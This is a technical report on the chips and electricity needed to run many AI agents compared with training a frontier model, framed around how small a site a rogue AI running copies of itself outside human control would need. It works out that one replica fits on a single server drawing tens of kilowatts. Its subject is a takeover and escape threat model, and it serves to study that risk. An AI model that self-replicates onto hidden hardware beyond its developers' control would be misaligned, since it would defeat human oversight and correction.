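# The power and computing hardware needed to run many AI agents, compared with training a frontier model

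## The question and the quantities needed to answer it

Training a frontier model occupies a very large cluster of specialised chips for months. The company then runs the finished model for as long as people want to use it, and each copy needs far less hardware than training did. This difference matters for AI safety because a rogue AI, meaning an AI system that acts outside any human's control and against its developers' intentions, might try to run a large population of copies of itself. Would it need a site like those that companies build for training, or would a much smaller one be enough?

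The answer determines how many countries and firms could host such a population, knowingly or not. In *What you need to know about AI data centers*, the research organisation Epoch AI expects most AI data centres to be built in the handful of countries that can supply the power. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, from the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, cites Oxford researchers who found suitable computing power for advanced AI in only 32 countries. Voronoi's *The World's AI Compute Hubs*, which also draws on Oxford work, lists 33, of which 24 have chips relevant to training. Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, reviewed 775 data centres outside the United States and caution that a local building does not guarantee sovereignty if a foreign firm runs it. If a population of copies needs a gigawatt campus, there are few enough possible hosts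 for governments to watch, but if it needs only a few megawatts, a great many ordinary commercial buildings could host it.

Published figures for the number of AI agents range from about 100,000 to several hundred million. The rogue-replication version of the *AI 2027* scenario has about 100,000 rogue instances by November 2026 and about a million in early 2027. *The Adolescence of Technology*, by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes a future system whose training hardware could afterwards run millions of instances. Holden Karnofsky's Cold Takes essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* gives a figure of several hundred million. Karnofsky assumes that a human-level system takes 10³⁰ arithmetic operations to train and 10¹⁴ operations a second to run. Dividing the first number by the second gives 10¹⁶ seconds of running time, enough for about 300 million copies to work for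 a year.

Amodei and Karnofsky both start with the hardware used to train a model and ask how many copies of the model it could run. Karnofsky also claims that a "relatively modest amount of property" safe from shutdown could house a huge population of AIs. Testing that claim requires the reverse calculation, which starts with a population and finds the smallest site that could run it.

### Training and inference

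A language model is stored as a very large file of numbers called parameters, or weights. Training sets these numbers. The model predicts the next piece of a text, an algorithm compares the prediction with the real text and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error, and the cycle repeats over an enormous body of data. Later stages of training also adjust the parameters, but they use the model's own attempts at tasks.

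Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, estimates that training a recent frontier model takes around 10²⁶ calculations. If every person on Earth did one calculation per second, this would take about 400 million years. Companies finish in a reasonable time by running hundreds of thousands of chips at once, and Epoch AI's *AI energy use* reports that the record power capacity of a single AI data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. According to Ostrovsky, experiments, dead ends and models that companies never release use many times as much computation as the final training run.

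Inference is running the finished model on an input to compute a continuation, which leaves the parameters unchanged. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, treats training as a fixed cost that yields a non-rival good, meaning that one party's use of the weights leaves them intact for everyone else, and any number of instances can use them without retraining. A rogue AI that has its own weights therefore doesn't need to repeat the training run or the years of experiments behind it, but it does need enough hardware to load the weights and compute with them.

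That hardware is still considerable. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) notes that frontier models are too large to run efficiently at scale on the amount of consumer equipment found in a household. It also notes that most AI computing power goes to operating models rather than training them. Running a single copy takes little computing power compared with a training run, but serving a billion users takes a lot even by that standard.

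### Tokens, parameters and FLOP

Language models read and write text in tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives a rule of thumb that a token of English is about four characters, or three quarters of a word. Many current models also write out a long stretch of reasoning before they answer. OpenAI does not show these tokens as answer text, but it counts and bills them as output, and the hardware has to produce them like any others. An AI system can therefore do much more work than its visible text suggests.

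The amount of arithmetic needed to process a token depends on the number of active parameters, which are those the model uses for that token. In a dense model, all parameters are active. Many large models instead use a mixture of experts, which divides much of the network into blocks and sends each token through only a few. An estimate also needs the total number of parameters, which determines how much memory the model fills.

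The unit of arithmetic is the FLOP, one operation on decimal numbers, such as a multiplication or an addition. (FLOP/s, with the stroke, is a rate: operations per second.) Two rules of thumb connect FLOP to model size:

- Training takes about 6 FLOP per active parameter per training token.
- Running takes about 2 FLOP per active parameter per token, whether the model is reading the token or writing it.

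Both go back at least to *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020). For each token, the forward pass multiplies each parameter by one number and adds the result to a running sum, which makes two operations per parameter. Training also needs a backward pass, which works out how each parameter contributed to the error. This takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass, or about four more operations, for a total of about six. Kaplan and colleagues wrote the rule for dense models. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the method behind its database of AI models, extends it to mixtures of experts by counting only the active parameters.

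The rules omit a second term in Kaplan and colleagues' full formula for the forward pass, which grows with the length of the context, the text that the model has in view. They dropped it because their contexts were short, mostly 1,024 tokens. In the standard architecture that they analysed, this term equals the first term, the 2 FLOP per parameter, once the context reaches twelve times the width of the network. For a network 8,000 numbers wide that is 96,000 tokens, and an AI system working through a large body of code can fill a context of that length. Newer designs reduce the extra computation, but 2 FLOP per parameter is still a low estimate for long tasks.

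A model with 100 billion active parameters, a round number chosen for illustration, needs 2 × 100 billion, or 200 billion, FLOP per token. Ostrovsky gives roughly 100 trillion calculations for a chatbot's reply, which is enough for 500 tokens on this model, so the two figures are consistent. The 10²⁶ FLOP of a recent training run would cover 500 trillion tokens. Epoch AI's guide to data centres puts the output of current frontier models at around 100 words a second, and a copy running at that speed all year would write about 4.2 billion tokens. On arithmetic alone, the training compute could run about 120,000 copies for a year.

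For the same budget, Karnofsky's method divides 10²⁶ FLOP by 10¹⁴ FLOP/s per copy, which gives about 32,000 copies running for a year, nearly four times fewer. His estimate of several hundred million copies assumed a training run ten thousand times larger than recent ones. The population therefore depends heavily on the size of the training run and the compute each copy needs. Neither calculation yet covers the building needed to run the copies, and both assume that chips always do arithmetic at full speed. In practice, a chip generating text spends much of its time fetching data from memory, and its efficiency depends on how many copies share it.

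### Replicas and agents

"Copy" and "instance" are ambiguous, so this report distinguishes between replicas and agents. A replica is one full set of model weights loaded on accelerators (chips built for AI arithmetic, such as Nvidia's GPUs). An agent is one running session of the model, with its own task and context, and many agents share one replica.

To produce a token, the accelerators must read the model's active weights from memory and then do the arithmetic. Agents can share a replica because the accelerators can read each weight once and use it for every agent waiting for a token. *Token economics* (2026), a technical post on the cost of serving models, separates this shared cost from two that each agent adds: the arithmetic, and reading the KV cache, which stores the agent's context so that the model need not reread it. Adding an agent to a replica therefore costs much less than running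 the first one, until arithmetic capacity or memory runs out. *Token economics* estimates that the economical number of simultaneous sequences is about 300 for a dense model and higher for a mixture of experts.

Some companies charge about six times the normal price for a fast mode that runs at about 2.5 times the speed. *Token economics* attributes the premium to smaller batches, in which fewer users split the cost of reading the weights. By the same reasoning, a slow mode at a tenth of the normal price is impossible, because normal service already splits that cost among so many users that only the per-agent costs remain.

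The most common error in this subject is confusing replicas with agents, which is easy to do because "instance" is used for both. Amodei's millions of "instances" are agents, because they act independently on unrelated tasks. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026), a study for data-centre planners, uses "model instance" to mean a replica. Its simulation sets a maximum request rate for each instance and then calculates how many instances the traffic requires. A reader who applies that meaning to Amodei's sentence will wrongly conclude that each of his millions of instances needs its own set of accelerators.

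A hypothetical example shows the size of the mistake. Suppose a replica takes 8 accelerators and serves 200 agents at a tolerable speed. A population of 100,000 agents then needs 500 replicas, or 4,000 accelerators. Assuming that every agent needs its own replica raises the answer to 800,000 accelerators. The opposite mistake is to divide 8 accelerators by 200 agents and conclude that a lone agent could run on a twenty-fifth of an accelerator, when it needs the whole replica.

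### Power and energy

Power is the rate of energy use, usually given for data centres in megawatts (MW), each a million watts, or gigawatts (GW), each a thousand megawatts. Energy is power multiplied by time, measured here in megawatt-hours (MWh). A site that draws 100 MW for 90 days uses 216,000 MWh, and a 10 MW site uses the same amount in 900 days. Epoch AI's guide converts energy back to power for Seattle, dividing its use of around 9 million MWh a year by the hours in a year to get an average draw of about 1 GW.

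Energy and power are easy to confuse in comparisons. Ostrovsky writes that the final training of Grok 4, a model that xAI released in July 2025, used as much energy as a town of 4,000 Americans would in a year. The energy comparison is correct, but the site needed far more power than such a town because it had to deliver that energy in a much shorter time. Because a population of agents has no finishing date, its needs are best measured in power, which determines the grid connection, the generators and the cooling, and so who could host the site.

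A figure in megawatts can refer to accelerator power, IT power or facility power. Accelerator power is the electricity that the accelerators and their memory draw. IT power also includes the ordinary processors, storage and network equipment. Facility power covers the whole site, including cooling and electrical losses. The ratio of facility power to IT power is called power usage effectiveness, or PUE. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) gives a typical PUE of around 1.3 for the largest AI sites. Smaller sites have higher ratios. Uptime Institute's *The growing PUE advantage of larger data centers* (2026) found an average of 1.52 in Uptime's latest survey, 1.36 when larger sites count for more, and 1.3 or lower at new large sites. An older, smaller building used to hide agents would probably have a PUE of about 1.5.

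The gap between the power drawn by the accelerators and the power drawn by the whole site is wider. For Nvidia's GB200 systems, Epoch AI multiplies three overheads: 1.53 for the rest of the server, 1.14 for other IT equipment and 1.4 for the facility at peak load. Together they come to 2.44, so well under half of the electricity reaches the GPUs. For the older H100, which analysts use as a standard unit of computing capacity, *Estimation* uses overheads of 1.82 for the server and 1.08 for the facility, the latter based on Google's very efficient sites. A 700-watt H100 then needs about 1.4 kilowatts of facility power. Replacing the 1.08 with the GB200 overheads for other IT equipment and the facility at peak load raises that to about 2.0 kilowatts.

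Those two values give a rough scale. The household column below uses Ostrovsky's figure of 29,000 watt-hours a day for an average American home, or a steady 1.2 kilowatts.

| Facility power | Average US homes | H100s it could run | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 MW | about 800 | 500 to 700 | Five or six modern racks of 72 GPUs |
| 100 MW | about 80,000 | 50,000 to 70,000 | Somewhat less than the 140 MW site that xAI brought online in 122 days |
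| 1 GW | about 800,000 | 500,000 to 700,000 | Seattle's average electricity use |

The hypothetical population of 100,000 agents would need 6 to 8 MW if its 4,000 accelerators were H100s. The mistaken count of 800,000 accelerators would need 1.1 to 1.6 GW, on the scale of the largest AI campuses yet built. A single confusion of terms can therefore account for the whole difference between the two answers to the opening question.

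### The order of the estimate

This section replaces the invented numbers with real ones, in an order that lets each step use the one before. The first step is to size the training run, which defines "a training-scale site" in chips and megawatts. The second is to find the hardware needed for one replica of the model. This is the minimum installation, because a smaller one can't hold the weights in usable form and so can't run any agents. The number of agents per chip can then be calculated from the replica, and the number per megawatt follows once the overheads above are included.

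An agent may write much faster than a person and never sleep, but it may also waste hours on a task that a person would finish, so the number of agents has to be converted into a number of human-equivalent workers. The network then determines whether all the chips must be in one place or can be in several buildings far apart. The last step is to determine the site or sites needed and compare their power demand with what particular countries and firms can supply.

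## Estimating the chips and power of a frontier training run

A training run needs a certain amount of chip time, which a developer can supply with many chips for a few weeks or fewer chips for many months. The hardware and power follow from the total FLOP in three steps:

1. Divide the total FLOP by the useful FLOP/s of one chip. This gives the chip time in chip-seconds.
2. Divide the chip time by the length of the run in seconds. This gives the number of chips.
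3. Multiply the number of chips by the facility power that each one needs.

A chip's useful speed is its peak speed multiplied by its utilisation, the share of the peak it achieves in practice. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) gives a peak of 989 trillion FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic for the H100 and its close relative, the H800. Large training runs typically reach 30–40% of peak, according to *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a white paper that Epoch AI prepared for EPRI, an American electricity research institute. Chips lose much of the rest waiting for data from memory or from each other, which is one reason training needs fast links across the whole cluster. At 40% utilisation, an H100 does about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP/s.

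xAI's Grok 4 makes a good worked example because it is the largest training run with a public estimate, which Epoch AI puts at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Dividing by 4 × 10¹⁴ gives 1.25 × 10¹² chip-seconds, or about 347 million H100-hours. On 100,000 H100s the run would take 145 days. At an efficient site, where each H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts of facility power, those chips would need 140 MW.

Changing the duration changes the size of the site but not the amount of work:

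| Length of run | H100s needed | Facility power |
|---|---|---|
| 100 days | 145,000 | 200 MW |
| 145 days | 100,000 | 140 MW |
| 200 days | 72,000 | 100 MW |
| 14 months | 34,000 | 48 MW |

In practice, developers finish in three or four months. EPRI gives 90 to 100 days for GPT-4, 90 days for Meta's Llama 405B and perhaps 120 days for Grok 3. The longest disclosed run among recent large models was Falcon-180B's, at 180 days. EPRI also cites a 2022 calculation by Sevilla and colleagues that no run should last longer than 14 or 15 months, because chips and algorithms improve so quickly that a competitor could start later, finish at the same time and get a better model. The size of the cluster therefore depends as much on competition as on the amount of computation required. A developer with no rivals could train a model like Grok 4 with under 50 MW by taking longer.

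### Checking the estimate against Grok 4's energy use

A site that draws 140 MW for 145 days uses about 490 gigawatt-hours (GWh). Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took only 310 GWh. It inferred a total of 246 million H100-hours from what is known about Grok 3 and an assumption about how far xAI scaled up. It then multiplied those hours by an average of 1.28 kilowatts per chip, which is the H100's 700 watts times 2.03 for other hardware, 1.2 for cooling and electrical losses, and 0.75 because average power during training is about three quarters of the peak.

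Most of the gap comes from chip time, because 347 million hours is 41% more than 246 million. Power per chip explains little of it, since 1.4 kilowatts is only about a tenth more than 1.28. Completing 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 246 million chip-hours would require each H100 to sustain 5.6 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, or 57% of its 16-bit peak, well above the 30–40% that EPRI reports as typical. Training in 8-bit arithmetic could explain this speed, because it doubles the chip's theoretical peak and would lower utilisation to about 29%. However, EPRI found in August 2025 that developers had trained most recent models in 16-bit.

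A simpler explanation, suggested by the figures for Grok 3, is that Epoch AI's FLOP and GPU-hour estimates for Grok 4 are slightly inconsistent. EPRI gives Grok 3 about 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP on at least 100,000 H100s. If xAI used 100,000 for 120 days, the run took 288 million H100-hours at 39% utilisation, which agrees with the procedure. Grok 4 was a larger run and should have needed more hours, but Epoch AI's estimate is lower. Epoch AI cautions that both estimates rely on public statements from xAI that are often vague. Grok 4's energy use is therefore uncertain by a factor of at least 1.5.

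The power needed for 100,000 H100s is better established. xAI's Colossus site in Memphis had a peak capacity of about 150 MW when it held that many, close to the calculated 140 MW. Applying the overheads Epoch AI used for Grok 4, without the reduction to average power, gives 170 MW. The number of chips xAI used for Grok 4 remains unclear, because Colossus later doubled to 200,000 chips and 300 MW. If xAI used all 200,000, the run needed about twice the power for half as long.

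### How reinforcement learning changes the estimate

The procedure assumes the same utilisation rate for the whole run, but the later stages of training use chips differently. In reinforcement learning, the model generates many attempts at a task, a program or another model scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely. Generating the attempts is inference, the same process used to serve users.

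The usual rules of thumb are that generating a token takes 2 FLOP per active parameter and training on it takes 6. If the developer trains once on every generated token, generation makes up a quarter of the arithmetic. Its share of chip time is larger, because chips run further below their peak speed when they generate text. For example, if utilisation is 10% for generation and 40% for the weight updates, generation takes 57% of the chip time. The share is higher still if the developer discards some attempts without training on them.

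Denain and Wu assume utilisation of 15–35% for pre-training, the stage in which the model learns from existing text, and 5–20% for reinforcement learning. The simulation in their appendix uses a lower range for reinforcement learning, 1–10%. A run that splits its FLOP equally between pre-training at 40% utilisation and reinforcement learning at 10% needs two and a half times as much chip time as one that runs at 40% throughout. For a run of Grok 4's size, 100,000 H100s would need a year instead of 145 days. The single-utilisation estimate could therefore be much too low for models that get much of their training from reinforcement learning.

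Such a run may not need a larger cluster, though. Groups of chips can generate attempts without exchanging data with each other at every step, so a developer can move some of this work to other sites. EPRI says the infrastructure for training reasoning models may differ from pre-training clusters and could make distributed training easier. As reinforcement learning takes a larger share of training, more of a developer's training hardware does work that ordinary serving hardware could do.

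### The growth of training power

OpenAI trained GPT-4 in early 2023 on a cluster that drew 22 MW, according to EPRI. By August 2025 the largest runs needed 100–150 MW. A strong model can be trained with much less power. EPRI estimates that training V3, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, took around 3 MW and about a tenth of the compute used for Llama 3 405B, which V3 matched or beat on benchmarks.

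EPRI forecasts the power needed for the largest runs by dividing the growth in training compute by the growth in hardware efficiency and run length, which both reduce power. Historically, compute grew roughly fourfold each year, while chips became about 1.4 times as efficient and runs about 1.26 times as long. Dividing 4 by 1.4 and then by 1.26 gives 2.27, close to the 2.2-fold annual growth in power that EPRI measured directly.

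Through 2030, the forecast assumes that compute grows about 4.2-fold a year, efficiency by 33–52% and run length by 10–20%. The higher efficiency figure includes a switch from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic. Run length grows more slowly than before because many runs already exceed 100 days and companies want to release new models often. EPRI drew thousands of random combinations from these ranges and found that power would probably grow 2.2- to 2.9-fold a year, with a middle estimate of 2.6. It forecasts that the largest runs will need 1–2 GW by 2028 and 4–16 GW by 2030.

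Small differences in annual growth produce most of that fourfold range. EPRI's trend line is at about 80 MW at the start of 2025. Five years of growth from there gives 4.1 GW at 2.2 times a year and 16.4 GW at 2.9 times a year. The largest actual run was above the trend line, at 150 MW, so applying the same growth rates to it would give higher figures.

There are better reasons to doubt the upper end than the lower. EPRI did not model whether anyone could supply the electricity, and 16 GW would be over 1% of all US generating capacity. It is also more than twice the capacity of the largest American power plant, which Ostrovsky puts at around 7 GW. The forecast treats its three growth rates as independent, but they may not be. If runs stop getting longer, developers may accept slower growth in compute instead of building larger clusters. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training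 compute since 2018 to longer runs, so the upper end could be much too high.

In July 2026, a year after Grok 4's release, Epoch AI still listed its training run as the largest known and had no comparable estimate for any newer closed model. The best available substitute is to extrapolate from Epoch AI's finding that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. That would put the largest run of mid-2026 at around 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, which would take about 720,000 H100s to complete in 100 days.

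A cluster of that size would have been hard to assemble in one place. Epoch AI puts the largest site at about 470,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 and 760,000 in late May 2026. A model released in mid-2026 would have trained mostly between those dates. Either its developer used several sites or trained for longer, or the largest run fell below the trend.

### The largest sites in 2026

By late November 2026, the largest AI data centre was Colossus 2 in Memphis, owned by SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). Epoch AI estimates its IT power at 1,246 MW. In early November, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) listed it at 946 MW, behind Amazon's New Carlisle campus in Indiana. Epoch AI bases these estimates on satellite images, permits and company statements, and expects about 80% of them to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

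The last column of the table shows how long each site would take to repeat a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP if every chip worked on it at 40% utilisation. A real run on so many chips would probably lose some efficiency.

| Site | Owner of the chips | IT power | H100-equivalents | Time to repeat Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI | 1,246 MW | 1,475,000 | 10 days |
| New Carlisle | Amazon | 1,037 MW | 818,000 | 18 days |
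| Stargate Abilene | Oracle | 824 MW | 1,019,000 | 14 days |
| Prometheus | Meta | 676 MW | 770,000 | 19 days |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 636 MW | 769,000 | 19 days |

By default, Epoch AI estimates a facility's peak power by multiplying its IT power by 1.2 for companies such as Google and Amazon and by 1.4 for others. These multipliers would put Colossus 2 at about 1.7 GW and New Carlisle at about 1.2 GW.

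Epoch AI finds that since August 2024 the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months, while the record for power has doubled every ten. These rates, about 3.3 times and 2.3 times a year, imply that computing per watt improves by a little over 40% a year, which matches EPRI's figure for leading chips. Colossus 2 needs about 0.85 kilowatts of IT power per H100-equivalent, compared with up to almost 1.3 kilowatts per chip for a server of eight actual H100s, which draws up to 10.2 kilowatts in total.

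Less efficient chips need much more power for the same work. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* lists Huawei's Horinger site in China at 170 MW of IT power and 81,000 H100-equivalents, or about 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. At the same utilisation, Horinger could still complete a run of Grok 4's size in about six months. The number of sites that could repeat a given training run therefore grows quickly, even while almost no sites can handle the newest runs.

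According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, and Epoch AI (2025) found that gigawatt-scale sites can take two years or less. Epoch AI dates the start of construction from permits or satellite images of land clearing, then looks for signs that the site has begun to draw power and, later, that it has reached 1 GW of facility power. Where it has no direct evidence of operation, it usually assumes that a building starts operating 150 days after its roof is complete, so the dates are approximate.

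Sites then continue to expand in large steps. New Carlisle had its first 300,000 H100-equivalents in June 2025 and passed 1 GW of IT power in October 2026. On 1 November 2026, Epoch AI recorded an increase at Stargate Abilene from 618 to 824 MW. The additional 206 MW exceeded the entire capacity of the site where xAI trained Grok 3.

Several owners plan larger campuses. Epoch AI expects that in 2028 Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin will reach 2,263 MW of IT power and New Carlisle will reach 1,925 MW. Campuses of that size could power the 1–2 GW training runs that EPRI forecasts by 2028, if their owners gave most of a campus to one run.

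### Why a campus is larger than its training run

Denain and Wu compared the cost of final training runs with total spending on computing for research and development, using an earlier estimate for OpenAI and stock-market filings for two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai. Final runs made up 9.6% of the roughly $5 billion OpenAI spent on this computing in 2024, 12.3% of Z.ai's spending and 22.6% of MiniMax's. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data, unreleased models and other research.

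Developers pay for all this because a failed large run is expensive. Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas explains in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that a company wants to be sure its algorithms are right before it commits to a long and costly run. Denain and Wu point out that a competitor who learns what works could repeat the result for a fraction of the original cost.

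These percentages are shares of spending, not of FLOP. Experiments tend to waste more chip time than the final run does on failed jobs, debugging and gaps between runs, so the final run's share of useful FLOP is probably higher than its share of spending. The sample is also only three companies, and the estimates for each are very uncertain. For example, MiniMax's share falls to about 12% if its video models are excluded.

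Serving customers takes another large part of the hardware. In August 2025 Epoch AI estimated that AI power demand was split roughly equally between training, experiments and inference. Training's share is larger in this estimate than in Denain and Wu's figures, partly because those figures cover only the runs that produced released models. EPRI cites a report that OpenAI expected to spend about $2 billion on inference in 2024. Adding this to the $5 billion for research suggests that final training runs took about 7% of OpenAI's computing budget that year.

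One campus often holds all these activities, sometimes for several companies. Epoch AI lists SpaceXAI, Anthropic and the coding company Cursor as users of Colossus 2, and OpenAI and Microsoft as users of Fairwater Atlanta. Chips also stay in use after the training run they were bought for. xAI trained Grok 3 and Grok 4 at Colossus 1, whose listed user is now Anthropic. EPRI adds that companies may build more than they need so that they have the option of a very large run. Amazon, for example, could use its planned 2 GW campus for one enormous training run by Anthropic, or divide it between smaller models and inference.

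A campus's power can also understate a training run's, since Google has trained Gemini models across data centres in several metropolitan areas. For most sites, though, the larger error is to overstate the run's power by assuming it uses the whole campus. EPRI's growth rates imply that the largest run of late 2026 will need roughly 0.4–0.8 GW of facility power, less than half of what Colossus 2 can probably draw. A run of Grok 4's size, spread over 145 days, would use about 7% of Colossus 2's computing capacity.

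## Finding the smallest installation that can run one replica

The minimum hardware for a replica depends on memory rather than arithmetic speed. DeepSeek V4 Pro is an open-weight model, so anyone can download and run it. It has 49 billion active parameters and needs about 98 billion FLOP per token. An H100 doing 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s could handle the arithmetic for about 4,000 tokens a second, enough for dozens of agents. But the latest version of the model takes up 893 GB, and an H100 has only 80 GB of memory, so running even a single agent requires at least twelve H100s.

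### The memory that the weights need

The weights take up roughly as much memory as the total number of parameters multiplied by the bytes per parameter. A parameter takes 2 bytes at 16-bit precision, 1 byte at 8-bit and half a byte at 4-bit. A mixture-of-experts model needs all its experts in memory, because the next token may go through different experts from the last one.

DeepSeek's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), describes two models, V4 Pro and the smaller V4 Flash. Moonshot AI released a larger model than either, Kimi K3, in July 2026. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 104 billion are active, according to its model card (Hugging Face, *Kimi K3*). All three models store most of their weights at 4 bits each.

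| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Size at half a byte each | Size of the released file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 284 billion | 13 billion | 142 GB | 160 GB |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 800 GB | 865 GB in April, 893 GB in August |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 1,400 GB | 1,561 GB |

The DeepSeek file sizes come from the software developer Simon Willison. *DeepSeek V4* (Willison, 2026) covers the April releases, and *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813* (Willison, 2026) covers the August update, which is listed as having 1.7 trillion parameters. The cloud company Hyperstack measured the K3 file when it downloaded the model.

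The files are 8–13% larger than the simple formula predicts, partly because the 4-bit format stores an extra scaling number for every 32 parameters, which adds about 6%. Developers also keep the more sensitive parts of a model at higher precision. In K3, these include the attention layers and the experts that every token uses, according to SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3*. V4 Pro stores its experts in 4 bits and most of its other parameters in 8, according to its model card (Hugging Face, *DeepSeek V4 Pro*).

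For K3, the difference determines which server can run it. AI data centres are usually built from servers with eight GPUs. The cloud company Vultr lists 179 GB of memory for each B200, a recent Nvidia GPU, so eight have 1.43 TB. A 1.4 TB model would just fit, but the real file is 130 GB too large. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026), a benchmark report from the chip analysts SemiAnalysis, confirms that K3 does not fit on one B200 server.

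### The memory that each agent adds

Besides the weights, the installation must hold each agent's KV cache, the working memory for its context. The makers of vLLM, an open-source program for running language models, calculate that V4 Pro needs about 10 GB for a context of a million tokens at 16-bit precision, and roughly half that at the lower precision used in practice. DeepSeek's previous design would have needed about 90 GB. The saving comes mostly from merging the stored entries for neighbouring tokens, with 4 tokens to an entry in some layers and 128 in others. *DeepSeek-V4* puts the resulting cache at about 2% of the size a common attention design would need. This implies that an agent with a full context would need around 250 GB on a conventional model of the same depth, which is more memory than three H100s have.

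K3 limits its cache by keeping a fixed-size summary, rather than an entry for every token, in 69 of its 93 layers. Only the other 24 layers need more memory as the context grows.

Even so, a replica close to the minimum has little space for agents. NVIDIA's *DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813*, a published recipe for V4 Pro, uses a server of eight H200s, which have the same processor as the H100 but 141 GB of memory each. The server has about 235 GB left after loading the weights. NVIDIA reports that it has space for about 3.1 million tokens in total, enough for three agents with million-token contexts, although at 5 GB per agent 235 GB would hold more than 40.

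The likely explanation is that every GPU keeps its own copy of the cache. Each GPU holds an eighth of the weights, or 112 GB, and by default vLLM keeps a tenth of the memory free as a safety margin. The remaining 15 GB per GPU is almost exactly what a cache of 3.1 million tokens requires. Other ways of dividing a model avoid the duplication, but they work best with many agents on many GPUs.

### Servers, racks and their power

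One H200 server is therefore enough for V4 Pro. Loading the weights takes 15 to 20 minutes on the first start. In NVIDIA's tests, with a few agents running at once, each received a little over 50 tokens a second.

K3 needs more hardware. According to vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), it can "barely fit" on one server of eight B300s, and it needs at least 16 of the older B200s, or two servers. A user post on Hugging Face lists the B300's memory as 288 GB, so eight have about 2.3 TB. K3 can also run on H100s, which are older still. On 28 July 2026, the day after the weights came out, Hyperstack ran it on 32 H100s in four servers, with its full million-token context. The system was answering requests eleven minutes after the software started, and the hardware rented for $64 an hour, or about $560,000 a year. But it would be slow for heavy use. Quilici and colleagues found that H100-generation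 GPUs run K3 poorly on long programming tasks, partly because nobody has tuned the software for them.

In its launch announcement, Kimi (2026) recommends 64 or more accelerators joined by fast links for serving customers efficiently. The minimum for running one replica is eight accelerators.

The H200 has the same 700-watt limit as the H100, so a server of eight should also draw up to about 10.2 kilowatts. For newer chips, Quilici and colleagues run their benchmark on about 2 MW of hardware with more than 1,000 chips, or roughly 2 kilowatts per chip. At that rate, an eight-GPU server would draw 16 kilowatts, and a GB300 NVL72, Nvidia's rack-scale system of 72 GPUs that act as one machine, would draw 144 kilowatts. The 2-kilowatt figure is an average over a mixed fleet, and the newest chips may draw more than the older ones. But it agrees with the earlier estimate, based on Epoch AI's overheads,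 that a megawatt of facility power runs five or six of these racks.

The table converts these figures to facility power at a PUE of 1.5, the likely value for a small or old building.

| Installation | Accelerator memory | IT power | Facility power | What it can hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 server, 8 H200s | 1.1 TB | 10 kW | 15 kW | V4 Pro |
| 1 server, 8 B300s | 2.3 TB | 16 kW | 24 kW | V4 Pro or K3 |
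| 2 servers, 16 B200s | 2.9 TB | 32 kW | 48 kW | K3 |
| 4 servers, 32 H100s | 2.6 TB | 41 kW | 61 kW | K3 |
| 1 rack, GB300 NVL72 | 20.7 TB | 144 kW | 216 kW | Nine replicas of K3 |

The smallest installation for K3 uses about as much electricity as 20 average American homes. A training run of Grok 4's size would take 145 days on 100,000 H100s and draw around 140 MW, nearly 6,000 times as much power.

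### The size of the leading closed models

Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI do not publish the sizes of their models, so the minimum installation for a closed model has to be worked out from outside estimates. Quilici and colleagues state that K3 is in the same range of parameter counts as Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5, and they use K3 as a stand-in for those models. This claim comes from analysts rather than Anthropic, and models in "the same range" could differ in size by a factor of two or more.

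An error of that size would not change the answer much. A model with twice K3's parameters, stored the same way, would fill about 3.1 TB and fit on two B300 servers. A model of K3's size stored in 16-bit form would fill 5.6 TB and need three servers. Even a model with ten times K3's parameters would take less than 16 TB in 4 bits and fit in one NVL72 rack. Whatever the true size of Mythos, one replica almost certainly needs less than a quarter of a megawatt.

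### Ways to run a model on less

The usual way to shrink a model is to lower its precision, but this has mostly been done already for the largest models. Yotta Labs (2026), a company that rents out computing power, points out that K3 has no easy fourfold reduction left because Moonshot already releases it in 4 bits. Moonshot also trained the model to tolerate the rounding, so its published benchmark scores already reflect any ability lost at 4 bits. Going from 4 bits to 3 would save at most another quarter, and the model would lose accuracy because it wasn't trained to tolerate 3-bit rounding.

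Another option is to keep the weights in a server's ordinary memory, which is much cheaper than GPU memory but slower. One of the B300 servers that Quilici and colleagues tested used 3 TB of ordinary memory to hold agents' caches, which is almost twice the size of the K3 file. To write a token for a lone agent, the hardware has to read all the active weights, which for V4 Pro is about 25 GB. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* (2026) puts the combined memory speed of eight H200s at 38.4 TB a second, and of eight B200s at 64 TB a second. If a server's ordinary memory delivered 0.5 TB a second, a figure assumed here for illustration, the server could write at most 20 tokens a second for that agent.

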